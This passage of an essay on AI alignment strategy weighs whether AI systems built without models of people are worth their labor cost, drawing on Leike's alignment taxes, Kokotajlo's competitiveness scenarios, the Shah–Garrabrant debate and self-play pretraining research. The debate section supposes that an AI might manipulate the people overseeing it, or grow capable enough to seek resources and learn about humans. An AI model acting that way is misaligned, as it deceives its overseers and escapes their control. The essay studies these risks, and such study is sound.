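When the task repeats, moderate stakes also reduce the number of uses before the specification becomes cheaper. If a miss costs $10,000, the lower miss rate is worth $150 per use, or one hour of labor, and the number falls from 22 to 14. If a miss costs $100,000, it falls to four.

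The miss rates are the weakest part of this example. If the formal route's rate were 1.5% instead of 0.5%, it would save money on a single use only if a miss cost more than $1.14 million. If its rate were 2%, the same as the assistant's, no miss would be expensive enough to justify it. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found that three of 100 statements were weaker than intended, even though an expert had reviewed them. That isn't a rate for engineering work, but it suggests that reaching 0.5% takes more than one careful reading, and the 40 hours have to include the extra checking. Nobody has good figures for the assistant's rate either.

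The operator could also spend more time reviewing the assistant's work. Suppose ten extra hours of review cut its miss rate from 2% to 1%. The assistant then costs $1,800 + 0.01L, which is cheaper than the quick review if a miss costs more than $150,000. Formalizing is the cheapest choice only if a miss costs more than $843,000. A comparison that assumes a fixed amount of review therefore makes formalizing look better than it is.

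### Which work favors a specification

Repeated optimization is the best case for a formal specification. A company that plans delivery routes every night can apply the same scoring function to each day's orders, so the function reaches 22 uses in about three weeks. Theorem proving is also a good case when a library already contains the definitions and the operator only needs to know that the theorem is true.

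Critical components, such as encryption code or pacemaker software, may have fewer uses, but their failures may do much more harm. Their engineers can also reuse the specification to check every later version.

The assistant needs far less labor for one-off jobs where a mistake does little harm. In the example, the formal route takes 40.1 hours and the assistant takes two. The assistant also tends to need less labor where requirements change often, and where the result depends on how people will react to it, as with a school lesson or the layout of a waiting room. A specification covers so little of what matters in those jobs that most of the review still has to be done.

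The third premise therefore holds for much everyday work but fails for some valuable technical work. Even where a specification is worth writing, a system without human models may not be worth using, because an assistant can also work to a formal specification. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude satisfied the statement already in Mathlib, as the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. On such a task, both kinds of system need the same specification, and an assistant saves labor only by helping to draft and check it. Labor cost is then a weak reason to reject the system without human models and no reason to prefer it. The choice depends on which system is safer and which is better at the task.

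### What developers compete on

The fourth premise treats labor as the main thing developers care about. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes how well an AI system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it is ready. Which matters most depends on the kind of competition. He illustrates this with three possible futures, without claiming they are the most likely.

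In the first scenario, whichever project reaches a certain level of capability first improves so fast that it gains control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. Forty hours of specification would hardly matter, but the time it takes to invent a way of training without human data might decide the race. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy, and the designs with the best combination of cost and performance spread, so the labor gap could be decisive. In the third, rival factions spend years on propaganda and alliances, and the quality of their AI advisers matters much more than the price. A low price would be the only advantage of a system that knows nothing about people, and its advice might be useless.

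An alignment tax is any extra cost of making a model safer. In his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers would leave for a cheaper rival. The formal route's 20-fold labor cost on a one-off job is far above that.

Much larger costs might be acceptable outside a market. Leike considers using AI for alignment research, which every developer has an interest in sharing. If this research normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% surcharge would raise that to only 11%. He thinks a cost 10 or even 100 times higher could be tolerable, depending on the figures. Much of alignment research is about what people want, which makes it awkward for a system without human models, but such a system might help with proofs about learning algorithms.

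The essay also contains evidence that users value being understood. People who compared answers preferred those of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. Both models had learned from human text, so the result doesn't isolate the value of human models. But it suggests that a capable system won't win many customers if they have trouble telling it what to do.

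Investors, however, sometimes fund approaches that give up existing shortcuts. Ineffable Intelligence is a London company founded by David Silver, who led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It plans to rely on reinforcement learning, with a reward that its trainers choose. A company statement in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* describes the aim as learning "without relying on human data".

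This counts against the idea that labor cost decides everything, but Ineffable isn't trying to leave out human models. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* (April 2026), Silver hopes for a system that will discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics. It could hardly discover new forms of government and economics without learning a lot about people.

### Shah's argument from competition

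Rohin Shah's case against these designs goes well beyond labor. In his 2019 reply, he argued that such systems would be less useful and that people will build the more useful kind unless something stops them. He thought it was probably technically possible to leave human models out, but that developers could realistically do so in only two situations.

One is strong global coordination against building dangerous systems. The other is a sudden, decisive lead by a single developer, who then uses it to keep others from building them. Shah found the second hard to imagine with a system that has no human models, because the AI couldn't consider how society would respond to its actions. Its developers would have to make the plan themselves and use the AI for something narrow, such as inventing a powerful technology. If they took the lead with another kind of system and gave up human models afterward,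 they would have time then to research systems without human models, so there would be little reason to do that research now.

Specialized products can survive next to a more useful general one, as route planners and theorem provers do, but their survival doesn't resolve Shah's concern about the general product. If somebody builds it before anyone has solved the problems with human models, the few engineers who chose a different tool won't have made the world safer.

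### Garrabrant's reply

Scott Garrabrant discussed this with Shah in a recorded conversation in 2021. He thought it plausible that an AI system confined to a subject like physics or engineering would be much easier to make safe than one that models people. He also saw a small but not negligible chance that such systems would be enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. He thought this chance justified more research, since he wasn't satisfied with any of the other plans.

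His main reason had changed since *Thoughts on Human Models*. He now stressed how hard it is to oversee a system by examining what goes on inside it. With enough work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A rule against all reasoning about people would be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation, even though it would forbid a lot of harmless reasoning.

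Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about solving the problem. He expected what a system learns about people to depend mostly on its task, and much less on whether people had trained it. Garrabrant pointed out that people often judge a system's reasoning as well as its answer, which tells the system more about them. Shah accepted this and guessed that, for a physics system, judging the reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold, a number he said he had made up. For a sales system, which has to know about people anyway, he guessed it might add 1%.

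He also doubted that a physics system would stay safe as it became more capable. If it became far more intelligent than people, it might seek more resources, start learning about the outside world and discover the humans in it. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

Garrabrant's reply is least developed on how physics or engineering alone would be enough. When a listener asked for a plausible story, he said he couldn't give a good one in terms of today's physics, although he had earlier mentioned that such a system might help invent brain scanning. Shah thought his own preferred plan, in which people oversee systems that learn from them, was over 100 times more likely to work.

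Labor came up only briefly. Garrabrant suggested that if nobody had ever worried about AI safety, the field would have stayed closer to what he was proposing, with systems that just solve problems. Shah said people would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is "such an easy way to do things" compared with writing down a reward function. Garrabrant thought Shah was probably right. This is a convincing prediction about what most developers will do, and the popularity of assistants since then supports it. But an operator with a narrow technical problem and a strong reason to want independent audits may still find the extra labor worthwhile.

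### Whether AI needs human data to be capable

In the same conversation, Shah took AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do some superhuman science without modeling people. But he would have bet against training a system that way to reason well about science in general, because learning how to reason from humans is much easier than discovering it from scratch. This doubt doesn't depend on how much labor it takes to write a specification.

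*Thoughts on Human Models* treats this problem separately from the difficulty of specifying tasks. Developers may want a system to reproduce effective aspects of human thinking, and these may be hard to separate from information about what people prefer. Even a perfect specification that took no work to write wouldn't help a system that couldn't meet it. If human data turned out to be unnecessary, someone would still have to write the specification.

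Games are the best-known evidence that AI can do without human data. Silver's teams at DeepMind built systems that beat the best programs at chess, shogi and Go, one of them without being given the rules. But a game has a winner, so its scoring function is already defined, and it contains only a tiny part of what a scientist needs to know. Silver himself told *Wired* that human data was like a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, according to Folha de Pernambuco.

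A more general test comes from Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two small neural networks together, both starting from random settings:

1. A generator writes short programs for a very simple computer that can, in principle, run any program.
2. The computer runs them, and each produces a sequence of bytes.
3. A learner practices predicting the next byte in each sequence.
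4. The generator earns a reward for programs that push the learner further in the direction it has recently been learning.

Choosing the reward took some care because rewarding sequences that are hard to predict would have led the generator to produce random bytes, from which the learner can learn nothing. The chosen reward led the generator to produce sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, and the learner improved much faster than one trained on programs drawn at random.

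Cowsik and colleagues trained their learner without any real-world data, but it got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as they used more computing power. It could also work out some simple tasks from examples, such as reversing a string of characters. The separation from real data wasn't complete, because they used real text and DNA to choose settings like the learning rate. The networks also had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

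To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying and repetition, from contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world. They suggest that a model's prediction error follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the model's size, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has received, D_u is the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so it can shrink the last term but not the one before it. Cowsik and colleagues therefore don't regard their method as a replacement for natural data.

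A system without human models, though, doesn't have to get all the missing information from people. A designer could supply the mass of the electron from laboratory measurements and leave out how people respond to flattery, even though both are contingent facts. No experiment has yet shown that a system trained this way can do general science or engineering.

Other researchers have used artificial data to reduce the need for human text or supplement it. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains a model on patterns from grids of cells that update by simple learned rules. The long-term hope is to do all the early training on such data, then use a small, carefully chosen set of human writing to teach the model what words mean. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses abstract data alongside ordinary text and reports better algorithmic skills, with benefits in code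 and informal mathematics. Both approaches still train on some human writing. A model trained on less of it would probably know less about people, but neither project set out to measure how much less.
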